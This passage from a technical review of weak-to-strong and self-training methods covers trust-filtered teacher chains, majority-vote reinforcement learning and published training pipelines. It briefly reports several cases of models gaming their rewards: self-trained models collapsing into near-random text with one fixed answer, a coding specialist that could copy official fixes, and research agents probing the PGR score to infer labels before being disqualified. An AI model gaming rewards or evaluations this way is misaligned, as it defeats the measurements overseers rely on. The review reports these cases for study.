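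Superfiltering is the only method here explicitly linked to weak-to-strong research. It calls itself "weak-to-strong" and cites Burns and colleagues as work in a similar spirit. But its difficulty score came from an earlier paper on instruction data by some of the Superfiltering researchers, and it doesn't use the confidence loss or any other technique from the OpenAI experiments. GPT-2 never supplies labels, so the student has no GPT-2 labeling errors to overcome.

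## Can the process be repeated without a better teacher?

Most of the teachers described so far taught one student and stopped. But if the student ends up better than its teacher, it could teach the next model, and the process could start again:

1. The current teacher labels a set of problems.
2. A filter discards the labels that look doubtful.
3. A student trains on the rest.
4. That student becomes the next teacher.

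Repeating the process has worked for a few rounds when each round brought in a larger pretrained model or some correct answers. A model that learns only from its own answers often improves at first, then stalls or collapses.

### A chain of larger models

Burns and colleagues tried the loop without a filter. They were interested in it for safety, because people might align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and so on. In their test, the smallest model taught a larger one, which taught a third, which taught the largest.

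Several small steps can beat one large step if students recover a larger share of a small gap than of a large one. Suppose four models of increasing size would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after training on correct labels. If the smallest teaches the largest directly and PGR is 0.1, the largest reaches 26%. If each model teaches the next and PGR is 0.5 every time, the second, third and fourth models score 30%, 45% and 62.5%.

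Chess puzzles fit this pattern, because PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student grew. Accuracy levelled off for larger students taught directly, but kept rising with the chain. The chain brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. PGR had not fallen with a wider gap on those tasks, so smaller steps could do little to improve it. Burns and colleagues concluded that a simple chain would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

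### Reading the teacher's internal states

A chain without a filter can pass mistakes from one model to the next. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to estimate the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct. The network takes as input the teacher's internal representation at the last token of its answer, rather than the answer's text. This can help because models often carry signs of an error internally even when the written answer looks confident.

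To train the trust function, the researchers needed problems with known answers. They had the teacher answer these problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the function to predict the marks. For multiple-choice questions, the problems came from MMLU, and the filter then worked on five other question sets. For mathematics, they came from MATH, and the filter worked on the harder problems of Omni-MATH. For chess, they came from other puzzles in the same collection. A trust function trained on one answer format worked poorly on another, so multiple-choice questions could not replace the labelled chess puzzles.

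The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples, with scores in percent:

| Student, teacher and test | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trust-filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, taught by 1B, multiple choice | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, taught by 0.6B, multiple choice | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by 1.7B, AIME | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
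| Qwen3-8B, taught by 1.7B, AIME | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| OLMo2-13B, taught by 1B, chess | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, taught by 0.6B, chess | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In most cases, students trained on the filtered labels did almost as well as those trained on correct labels, but filtering did not account for all of their improvement. On AIME, where the students trained by reinforcement learning, unfiltered labels already produced most of the gain. Only 69% of the mathematics labels that the filter kept were correct.

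In the last row, the student's advantage over ordinary training on correct labels came mostly from which puzzles the filter selected. When the student trained on the same puzzles with correct moves in place of the teacher's, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves, so the row is not evidence that a weak teacher's labels are better than correct ones.

Chess was also the test of repeated rounds. The chain began with Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 6.9% of the puzzles, and ended with Qwen3-14B. These are the students' scores in percent:

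| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the 14B student, the chain added 1.0 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. Part of that gain came from having a larger teacher at the end, since one filtered step from Qwen3-8B reached 46.1%.

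These are the best results for the loop so far, but it was not self-sufficient. Every student was a larger pretrained model than its teacher, so a chain like this ends when there is no larger model. Each trust function uses one particular teacher's internal states, so a new teacher needs a new trust function, which must be fitted with labelled problems. The researchers chose chess because it has enough labelled problems for several rounds.

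### What a strict filter throws away

A developer who has no correct answers to check against can instead filter the teacher's answers by consistency. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* had the teacher answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the question only if enough of the answers agreed. A stricter threshold gave more accurate labels, but beyond a certain point the student performed worse.

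The discarded questions were disproportionately hard. On MATH's scale of 1 to 5, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 in the full set to 2.66 at the strictest threshold. The share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. A stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions, which may explain some of the decline in the student's scores.

The trust function had a similar bias towards easy chess puzzles, yet its students did well. Sampling unfiltered puzzles with the same mix of difficulty helped Uzunoğlu and colleagues' 1.7B and 4B students but slightly hurt their 8B and 14B ones. So a preference for easy problems may help small students but slightly hurt large ones.

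One remedy is to let the improved student answer the questions its teacher could not. After the first round, the student answered each discarded question several times, and the researchers added back the questions with consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. With Llama 3 8B teaching Llama 3 70B, the student scored 75.2% on GSM8K with unfiltered labels, 80.3% after filtering and 81.5% after the recovered questions were added. The same student scored 80.4% when trained on correct answers.

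The recovered labels needed filtering too. In one comparison, adding only the consistent labels raised the score from 80.1% to 81.5%, but adding all of them lowered it to 78.8%.

The researchers tried a third round only with DeepSeek models, and it improved the scores very little. The best GSM8K score rose from 72.9% to 73.8%, or 11 more problems out of 1,319, and the best MATH score rose from 21.8% to 22.4%, or 3 more out of 500. They tried three thresholds on each test, and only one of the three clearly beat the previous round.

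### When a model is its own teacher

Without a larger model, the student has to learn from its own labels. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) tested this on eight datasets covering skills such as mathematics, planning and common sense. One copy of a strong model was trained on a weak model's labels and then relabelled the questions. A second copy, trained on the new labels, got fewer answers right than the first. Mixing the two sets of labels helped, but the result was still worse than training on the weak model's labels alone.

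Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence and a lack of variety. A model's own answers mostly repeat what it has already learned, so training on them makes it more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct answers. They used no filter in this test, which may be why relabelling failed when it had worked in the previous experiment.

Reinforcement learning allows many more rounds, since the model can produce new labels at every step. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts that reach the most frequent answer, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

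Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), using 32 attempts per problem. When the model trained on MATH or old AIME problems, its best score on new competition problems was about double its starting score and matched that of reinforcement learning with correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its score at first matched that of training with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the score that correct answers gave, and then collapsed.

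By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is the easiest way to earn the reward, because the attempts then always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a similar sharp decline in three other Qwen models trained on MATH.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways:

- They stopped training when the score on a small labelled set peaked. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough.
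- They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training was stable, and the results were comparable.
- They trained on the third of the problems where the original model's attempts agreed most. Performance reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

The last of these is a form of easy-to-hard supervision in which the model's own agreement decides what counts as easy.

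### Why wrong votes can still help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Majority voting rewards the wrong answer, and a model trained on that problem alone would end up giving it every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general case. On this account, majority voting can only reinforce the answers a model already gives most often.

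Training on many problems at once is different, because they all change the same weights. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) estimated that a problem's own label causes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the batch as a whole still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

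As with a weak teacher's labels, the pattern of errors in the rewards matters more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of correct rewards at random, the expected direction of training did not change. Reversing the same share by a rule based on solution length lowered agreement with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means identical. When the rule reversed 31%, training pointed slightly in the wrong direction. Majority-vote errors behaved like random errors on all five models they measured.

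They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Rewards based on majority voting raised the success rate of single attempts by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from rewards based on correct answers. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. Training on majority votes therefore mostly made a single attempt about as good as a vote had been before training.

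The runs were too short to test for the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. The two groups also disagree about fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model supplied much less of the useful training signal than fresh ones, though they were nearly as accurate. Fixed labels may be less effective in a short run but safer in a long one.

### Which models can learn from weak rewards

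Most of these experiments used Qwen models, and other models do not always respond the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. It tested three weakened forms of RLVR: training on as few as eight problems, replacing correct answers with wrong ones, and using rewards that the model generated itself.

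The models that learned well took longer to reach their maximum training reward. Rahman and colleagues consider the reward saturated when it first reaches 99% of its highest value, after which further training adds little. Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH problems it had not trained on, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

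Llama was apparently memorising, and it also learned wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama's results got worse at 50%. Only the Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority voting. Rewards based on a model's own confidence led to collapse in every setting.

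Llama failed even though its attempts were more varied than Qwen's. It lacked faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that support the final answer. Another language model judged faithfulness, and on mathematics it found that many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that did not justify them. If a model can reach the rewarded answer without sound steps, reinforcement learning creates little pressure to improve the steps.

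To see whether preparation could fix this, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from full worked reasoning and another from final solutions only. Some versions had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Learning from worked reasoning made the model's reasoning more faithful and its reward slower to saturate, and the model improved even with eight problems or majority voting. Learning from final solutions alone did not have this effect. Combining the mathematical text with worked reasoning made the gains much larger, and only this combination worked in all three settings.

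The worked reasoning may have helped for other reasons, such as teaching the model to write longer solutions, so the experiment doesn't prove that faithfulness is the cause. The researchers had also kept only worked examples with correct final answers, so the model could learn from weak rewards partly because it had first learned from reliable examples.

### Eliciting ability or adding it

*SeRL* (2025) cites the view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to do in one attempt what it could already do in many. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts may learn to solve it on the first. If that is all RLVR does, repeating it can only bring the model closer to a limit set by pretraining.

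The question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) therefore built models with a known limit. They filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade. They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this text, and matching control models on unfiltered text.

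The filter kept just 2.5% of 6,000 passages above fifth-grade level in a separate test collection, and only three of those it kept contained concepts that were really too advanced. The 5B model, when asked about Schrödinger's cat, answered that it is a cat with two faces.

Li and colleagues then tried to push the models past fifth grade in mathematics:

- **Larger size.** Scores rose within the elementary material and somewhat in grades 6 and 7, where problems still resemble elementary arithmetic. In grade 8 they stayed near the bottom at every size.
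- **Further training.** Fine-tuning followed by GRPO improved elementary mathematics considerably but more advanced mathematics only modestly. The control model gained much more on the advanced problems. Using advanced problems in the GRPO stage worked no better than using elementary ones.
- **Worked examples in the prompt.** These helped a little on elementary problems and not at all on harder ones.

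Even with 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the 5B model solved fewer than half as many problems as the control. This probably explains much of why GRPO failed, since it provides no training signal on a problem when every attempt fails.

Li and colleagues summarize their result as "Elicitation, not acquisition" on their project page, but they also list whether reinforcement learning can create new capabilities as an open question. They fine-tuned the model only on elementary material, so it had no thorough training in algebra before reinforcement learning. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they tried only limited amounts of training. Larger models may learn more from examples and exploration.

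Some results, though, show models doing more than settling on the answers they already favoured. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH problems. After the model was trained on other problems with majority-vote rewards, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance would explain. But the model may already have produced those right answers occasionally, in which case training only made them more common. The gains of *Cog-DRIFT* on previously unsolved problems are stronger evidence, but that method needs someone to supply easier versions of the problems and the correct answers, which a closed loop does not have.

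On long problems, it is also hard to distinguish eliciting an ability from adding one. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about 0.5% of the time. If training raises that to 99%, it succeeds about 61% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems it almost never solved before, and those solutions can serve as training data for the next round. Repeated rounds of training could therefore extend what a model can do for some time by making familiar steps more reliable. LittleLearner's results suggest that this would work less well when a problem needs a step the model has never seen.

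## Which published training pipelines for large models have used these techniques?

NVIDIA used repeated rounds of training to build Nemotron-4 340B, an open model with 340 billion parameters released in 2024. A weaker model generated the first training data, and a partly trained version of Nemotron generated the next. Other large models have since learned from older or smaller models, though many of those teachers were not weaker at the task they taught.

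Published accounts of these pipelines fall into three grades. A method is "measured" if the developer describes it and compares results with and without it, "described" if the developer explains it without this comparison, and "stated" if the developer only mentions it. Olmo 3 is a measured case, and its preference stage contrasted a 32B model's answers with a 0.6B model's. Most of the other cases are only described or stated.

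### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA worked on the model's chat training while pretraining was still under way. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the procedure "iterative weak-to-strong alignment":

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open chat model from the French company Mistral, wrote dialogues and preference data.
2. NVIDIA trained an unfinished checkpoint of the 340B base model on this data. The resulting chat model beat Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.
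3. That chat model wrote new data of higher quality, and NVIDIA used it to train a later checkpoint.

Models wrote more than 98% of the data NVIDIA used for fine-tuning and preference training, and people annotated about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA concluded that a teacher model does not limit how capable its student can become.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because even the first 340B student checkpoint was a better base model than the one underneath Mixtral's chat model. For example, if a teacher scores 60%, and its student scores 66% but would score 80% with the best possible data, the student has surpassed its teacher but recovered only 30% of the gap between 60% and 80%. NVIDIA's account of the procedure doesn't include a score for the student trained on the best possible data, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is unknown.

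NVIDIA also filtered the data with a reward model, which it built on the 340B base model and trained on 10,000 examples of human preference data. The reward model rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and NVIDIA discarded dialogues that scored below a threshold. To choose the better answer in preference pairs, NVIDIA used a language model in early rounds and the reward model in later ones. The reward model was far better at separating similar answers. On the hardest chat comparisons in a public test, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model. For mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program could check, NVIDIA used those checks instead.

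A weak model wrote the first answers, but they were filtered with the help of human preferences, a 340B model and automatic checks. A person supervising a superhuman model would not have a filter as capable as the model itself.

NVIDIA also used "weak" in an unusual way, ranking models by their evaluation scores regardless of size. In the second round, the teacher and student both had 340 billion parameters, so that round was more like a model teaching a later version of itself than GPT-2 teaching GPT-4.

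NVIDIA attributes the improvement to both better base models and better data, but its account of the procedure gives no scores for the two intermediate chat models. Training the same checkpoint separately on each round's data would have separated the two causes. The report does give scores for the stages of the final model's training. Three rounds of preference training, in which the reward model estimated how much better one answer was than another, raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 61.7% to 79.9%. Because this stage relied on a strong judge, the gain provides little evidence about Mixtral's value as a teacher.

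### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had developed "new, scalable alignment techniques" for training larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller ones. The launch page, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), has nearly the same sentence but omits the word "alignment". In both documents, OpenAI credits the techniques with better steerability, understanding of nuance and natural conversation.

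The missing word probably does not mean much. The launch page's safety section mentions new supervision techniques and OpenAI's hope that they will help align more capable models. Customers would notice the benefits that both documents list. On the system card's tests, GPT-4.5 was about as good as GPT-4o at refusing to produce disallowed content. OpenAI may have regarded the techniques as both alignment work and a way to make a better product.

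Neither document identifies the smaller models or explains whether they wrote, chose between or scored answers, how much data they produced, or how OpenAI filtered it. Neither compares GPT-4.5 with a version trained without that data. The launch page reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the category, but GPT-4.5 also had much more pretraining, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the new techniques.

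The smaller models may not have been weaker than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had already released, scored 87.3%. OpenAI did not say whether o3-mini supplied any of the data. GPT-4.5 is therefore evidence that a leading developer used small models to help train a large one, but not clear evidence of weak-to-strong supervision.

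### Older and smaller teachers

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) points out that the best teacher available for pretraining a frontier model is often a previous-generation model, which may be weaker than the student. Its experiments combined ordinary next-token training with imitation of a teacher. When the two were suitably balanced, teachers that were smaller or less trained than the student still improved it, and strengthening the teacher sometimes made the student worse. The student always had the correct next token to learn from, so the teacher supplemented ground truth rather than replacing it. These results support the technique, but they come from controlled experiments, not from the training of a released model.

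Moonshot AI used its older K1.5 model as a teacher for Kimi K2, which has more than a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K1.5 and in-house specialists wrote candidate responses for fine-tuning, which language models or human judges then evaluated and filtered. For tasks that involved software tools, Moonshot kept only the attempts that met written success criteria, and for programming it also ran the code. The report does not compare K1.5 with any other teacher, so it does not show how much the choice mattered.

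NVIDIA's later model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, had a teacher less than a quarter of its size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated the reasoning for Ultra's competitive programming data: 1.2 million examples in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million that used tools. It also generated about 21,700 examples of long research sessions and the examples that first taught Ultra to reason at medium length.

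NVIDIA chose GPT-OSS-120B for its strong reasoning and the length of its answers. GPT-OSS-120B had already been post-trained, whereas Ultra was still a base model, so although it was the smaller model, it may not have been the weaker one. Automatic checks also provided some of the supervision. For GPU programs, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 helped write several candidates for each task. NVIDIA rejected those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest.

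For safety training, NVIDIA used an even smaller specialist, a translation model with 4 billion parameters (less than 1% of Ultra's size), to translate its English safety examples into six languages. This added about 90,000 examples to the original 45,000. To catch bad translations, NVIDIA translated each example back into English and removed it if its similarity to the original fell below 0.8, which eliminated 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. A small model can be useful here because translation is a narrow task and translating back is an easy way to check the results. The English examples already contained the right safety behaviour, so Ultra did not have to infer it from a weak teacher.

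### Many specialists, one student

Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialist models. NVIDIA made the ones it describes by training Ultra itself further in a single area, such as software engineering, office work or web search, so they were not small. One specialist learned to resist malicious instructions hidden in the documents and records that an AI agent reads. NVIDIA used specialists because training on every area at once left too few examples of each in any batch.

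To combine them, Ultra attempts tasks from all the areas, and the specialist for that area scores each token Ultra writes:

score = log(specialist's probability) − log(Ultra's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and Ultra gives it 0.3, the score is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If both give it the same probability, the score is 0 and the token has no direct effect. This is imitation applied to the student's own attempts. Copying a smaller model's limits hurt the 7B student of Feng and colleagues. That risk is much lower here because Ultra's specialists have the same capacity as Ultra and extra training in their own areas.

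NVIDIA went through this process twice. After the first round, it trained new specialists from the improved Ultra, then distilled them into Ultra along with some of the old ones. The process needed no larger model, and it did not rely on the model's own judgment of its work. The software specialist, for example, earned a reward when its changes to a program passed hidden tests. NVIDIA had to delete later versions of the code from each test environment and block downloads, because the specialist could otherwise have found and copied the official fix.

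NVIDIA repeated the approach in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes specialists that branched from the same checkpoint as the student, so any differences between them came from later training. Some of the student's benchmark scores peaked after a few steps of distillation and then fell, and the best time to stop varied by skill.

DeepSeek likewise combined more than ten specialists into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does not describe them as smaller than the student, and DeepSeek designed its training software to handle teachers with trillions of parameters each. The student matches a specialist's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one it wrote, which DeepSeek found more stable. Each specialist is probably stronger than the student in the area it teaches, so distillation from specialists is probably not weak-to-strong supervision, even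 though the student ends up better overall than any of its teachers.

### Judges trained on checkable tasks

Easy-to-hard supervision is less visible in these reports, but Kimi K2's training includes something close to it. Moonshot wanted to reward good answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing, which can't be checked automatically. So it had K2 write several answers and then act as a critic, comparing them in pairs against written criteria.

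During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have automatic checks, so that learning to judge those tasks accurately would also improve its judgement on subjective ones. This is easy-to-hard supervision if "easy" means easy to check. Moonshot's account gives a reason why the skill should carry over but no measurement of whether it did. This gap is significant because being good at judging whether code passes its tests may have little to do with being good at judging a poem.

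Moonshot also used a model to choose training problems. It measured how often an earlier stage of K2 solved each problem and kept those of moderate difficulty. This differs from using a small model to choose data for a large one, because K2 was used to filter its own training data.

Some pipelines use small filters in pretraining. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* cites Meta's 2024 work on Llama 3 as an example of using model-generated data to train text-quality classifiers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data, NVIDIA used one of its reward models to choose the best of several answers from GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The account of that step does not describe the reward model as weak or small.

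### When the stronger model teaches

Several developers describe the opposite arrangement, in which a stronger model helps train a weaker one. Alibaba used what it calls strong-to-weak distillation to build its smaller Qwen3 models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says this greatly reduced the compute required. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the same about the small models in a family that handles images as well as text.

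Developers can also use a stronger model from another company as the teacher. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models separate from Kimi K2, reports that the fine-tuning data came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (*Kimi K3*, 2026). During one phase of fine-tuning, the K2-Horizon team did not filter the examples for correctness, which is a reasonable risk with a strong teacher but would be a much larger one with a weak teacher.

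The table covers both directions. "Level" means the teacher was about the same size as the student or started as a copy of it.

| Model | Technique | Role of the other model | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, first round | Iterative weak-to-strong alignment | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote chat and preference data | Weak to strong | Described |
| Nemotron-4 340B, second round | Iterative weak-to-strong alignment | An earlier 340B chat model wrote the data | Level in size, weaker in score | Described |
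| GPT-4.5 | Data derived from smaller models | Unknown | Small to large | Stated |
| Kimi K2 | Fine-tuning on filtered responses | K1.5 and specialists wrote candidates | Older to newer | Described |
| Kimi K2 | Critic updated on checkable tasks | K2 judged its own open-ended answers | Easy to hard | Described |
| Olmo 3 | Contrasting preference pairs | Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected answers, Qwen3-32B the preferred ones | Mixed | Measured |
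| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Fine-tuning on a smaller model's solutions | GPT-OSS-120B wrote code and research examples | Small to large | Described |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Translation of safety data | A 4B specialist translated examples | Small to large | Described |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.5 Super | Distillation from specialists | Specialists scored the student's tokens | Level | Described |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Distillation from specialists | Specialists supplied token probabilities | Sizes not given | Described |
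| Small Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL models | Strong-to-weak distillation | Stronger models taught smaller ones | Strong to weak | Described |
| K2-Horizon | Fine-tuning on outside models' data | Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote examples | Mainly strong to weak | Described |

Only the first row is a clear case of a weaker model from outside the family teaching a stronger one, and even there a strong reward model helped filter the data. A developer behind the frontier can usually find a stronger open model to learn from, so it has little reason to use a weak teacher except to save money. Developers at the frontier have more need of weak teachers, but they may also have commercial reasons not to publish their methods, and OpenAI's single sentence about GPT-4.5 gives little detail. Published reports may therefore understate how often developers use weak teachers.

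### Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic has published a more direct test of whether a weak-to-strong method works in its own training system. The method came from the April 2026 experiment described earlier, in which Claude agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. The project cost about $18,000.

The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 was not the one that scored 0.97. It was another of the agents' better ideas, EM Posterior, which had reached 0.78 on the small models. (Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, which does not match the more detailed research post.) The method tries to correct the teacher's labels before the student trains on them:

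1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it favours one.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher's label is for each kind of question, based on the teacher's confidence, the strength and consistency of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the student's preference with the teacher's label using Bayes' rule, and train the student on the result.
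4. Repeat the estimate and the training twice, using the trained student's predictions.

Suppose the student assigns an 80% probability to answer A being better, but the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on questions like this. The weight for A is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the weight for B is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The combined probability of A is 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%, so the method chooses A instead of the teacher's label. If the student assigned 50% to each answer, the weights would be 0.20 and 0.30, giving A a 40% probability, and the method would keep the teacher's label.

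This is roughly what went wrong on Sonnet 4, where the half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences between answers were too weak to be much use in correcting the labels. They suspect they failed to elicit what the model knew. They had asked it only for an immediate choice of A or B. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not test this.

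There were early signs of the problem in the small-model experiments. When the researchers applied two of the agents' chat methods to other tasks, the second-best method reached a PGR of 0.75 on checking mathematics but made results worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate on code.

The agents also found shortcuts that had nothing to do with weak supervision. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to check whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and used the change in the PGR score to infer the correct label. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but methods that pass inspection can still depend on quirks of one dataset or one pair of models.

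The trial tested one method on one production dataset, so it cannot show that weak-to-strong supervision is unable to help a large commercial model. It does show that a high PGR on small models guarantees little about results on a large one. The method could correct Sonnet 4's teacher only if Sonnet 4 already had usable preferences of its own, and a developer could check for those cheaply before paying for a full training run.

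## Did the safety research lead to these uses?

As far as the published evidence shows, the safety research mostly did not lead to these uses. Several research teams took the name "weak-to-strong" from OpenAI's 2023 experiments, and NVIDIA says those experiments inspired part of its work on Nemotron-4 340B. But the techniques that raised scores or cut costs usually came from elsewhere. The clearest examples of influence are academic experiments that copied OpenAI's set-up and one research grant.

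A paper's citations can show which ideas it drew on, its acknowledgements can show who funded it, and its author list can show who worked on it. None of these can show what would have happened without the safety research, so that question needs a separate argument.

### What a citation can show

A citation shows that researchers knew of an earlier work by the time they finished writing, but not when they learned of it. They often finish an experiment before searching for related papers to cite. They also pick up ideas from talks and colleagues without citing anything. For example, Ankner and colleagues don't cite the OpenAI experiments in their paper on pruning, but that doesn't show whether they had heard of them.

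The sentence around a citation is more informative than the citation itself. It usually fits one of four kinds:

- Method taken over: the authors use a technique, measure or dataset and credit its source.
- Stated inspiration: the authors write that an earlier work gave them the idea, then build something of their own.
- Resemblance noted: the authors point out a similarity or a contrast without claiming that the earlier work shaped theirs.
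- Background: the authors cite the work as an example of a problem or a field.

Only a later paper's use of a method from the safety research comes close to proving that the research influenced it. Authors who say the research inspired them should know, but they also have reasons to connect their work to a famous paper. A paper that only notes a resemblance or cites the research as background may not have been influenced by it at all.

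A total citation count mixes all four kinds and does not separate capability papers from the many safety and theory papers on the same subject. Even a large total for Burns and colleagues would not show that they had helped anyone train a better model.

### How seven teams cite the OpenAI experiments

The table sorts seven works by their strongest link to Burns and colleagues. Six use this kind of supervision to make models more capable. The seventh, by Sun and colleagues, is a safety paper whose method also raised mathematics scores.

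| Work | What the authors write | Kind | "Weak-to-strong" in the title or a method's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | Weak-to-strong generalisation inspired the procedure | Stated inspiration | Yes |
| Li and colleagues (Superfiltering) | The two methods share a similar spirit | Resemblance noted | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | The work is related but has a different aim | Resemblance noted | Yes |
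| Feng and colleagues (Direct On-Policy Distillation) | The goal is the same but the supervisor is different | Resemblance noted | Yes |
| Geng and colleagues (delta learning) | It is an example of research on supervising models beyond human ability | Background | No |
| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3) | The preference data follows Geng and colleagues | Method taken over, but from Geng and colleagues | No |
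| Sun and colleagues | A model trained on all the data serves as the ceiling | Method taken over, in small part | No |

Four of the six capability works use the name, one states inspiration, and none credits Burns and colleagues with a component of its method.

NVIDIA is the most explicit about the influence of the safety research. It describes its procedure as "Inspired by weak-to-strong generalization" and concludes that "we can elicit strong capabilities with weak supervision", which is almost the subtitle of the OpenAI paper. The influence is harder to see in the procedure itself. NVIDIA wanted to know which model should generate its data, how the generator's strength affects the data, and how to improve the generator. It started with Mixtral because Mixtral was a strong model with a permissive licence, and switching to a better generator as soon as one existed was an obvious next step.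 The OpenAI work may have given NVIDIA some confidence that a weaker generator would not hold the student back.

Elsewhere in the same report, NVIDIA credits other people for specific methods. To get a varied set of prompts, it adopted an approach similar to two earlier projects, UltraChat and CAMEL. For its coding data, it combined two existing ways of having a model invent new exercises from old ones. NVIDIA took over these methods, and it describes them in clearly different wording.

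Li and colleagues wrongly describe the OpenAI experiment as using a weaker ChatGPT to generate data for fine-tuning GPT-4. Burns and colleagues used teachers as weak as GPT-2, which labelled existing examples instead of writing new ones. This mistake suggests that the experiment was not the starting point for Superfiltering. Li and colleagues present their method as extending the 2020 work of Coleman and co-authors to instruction data.

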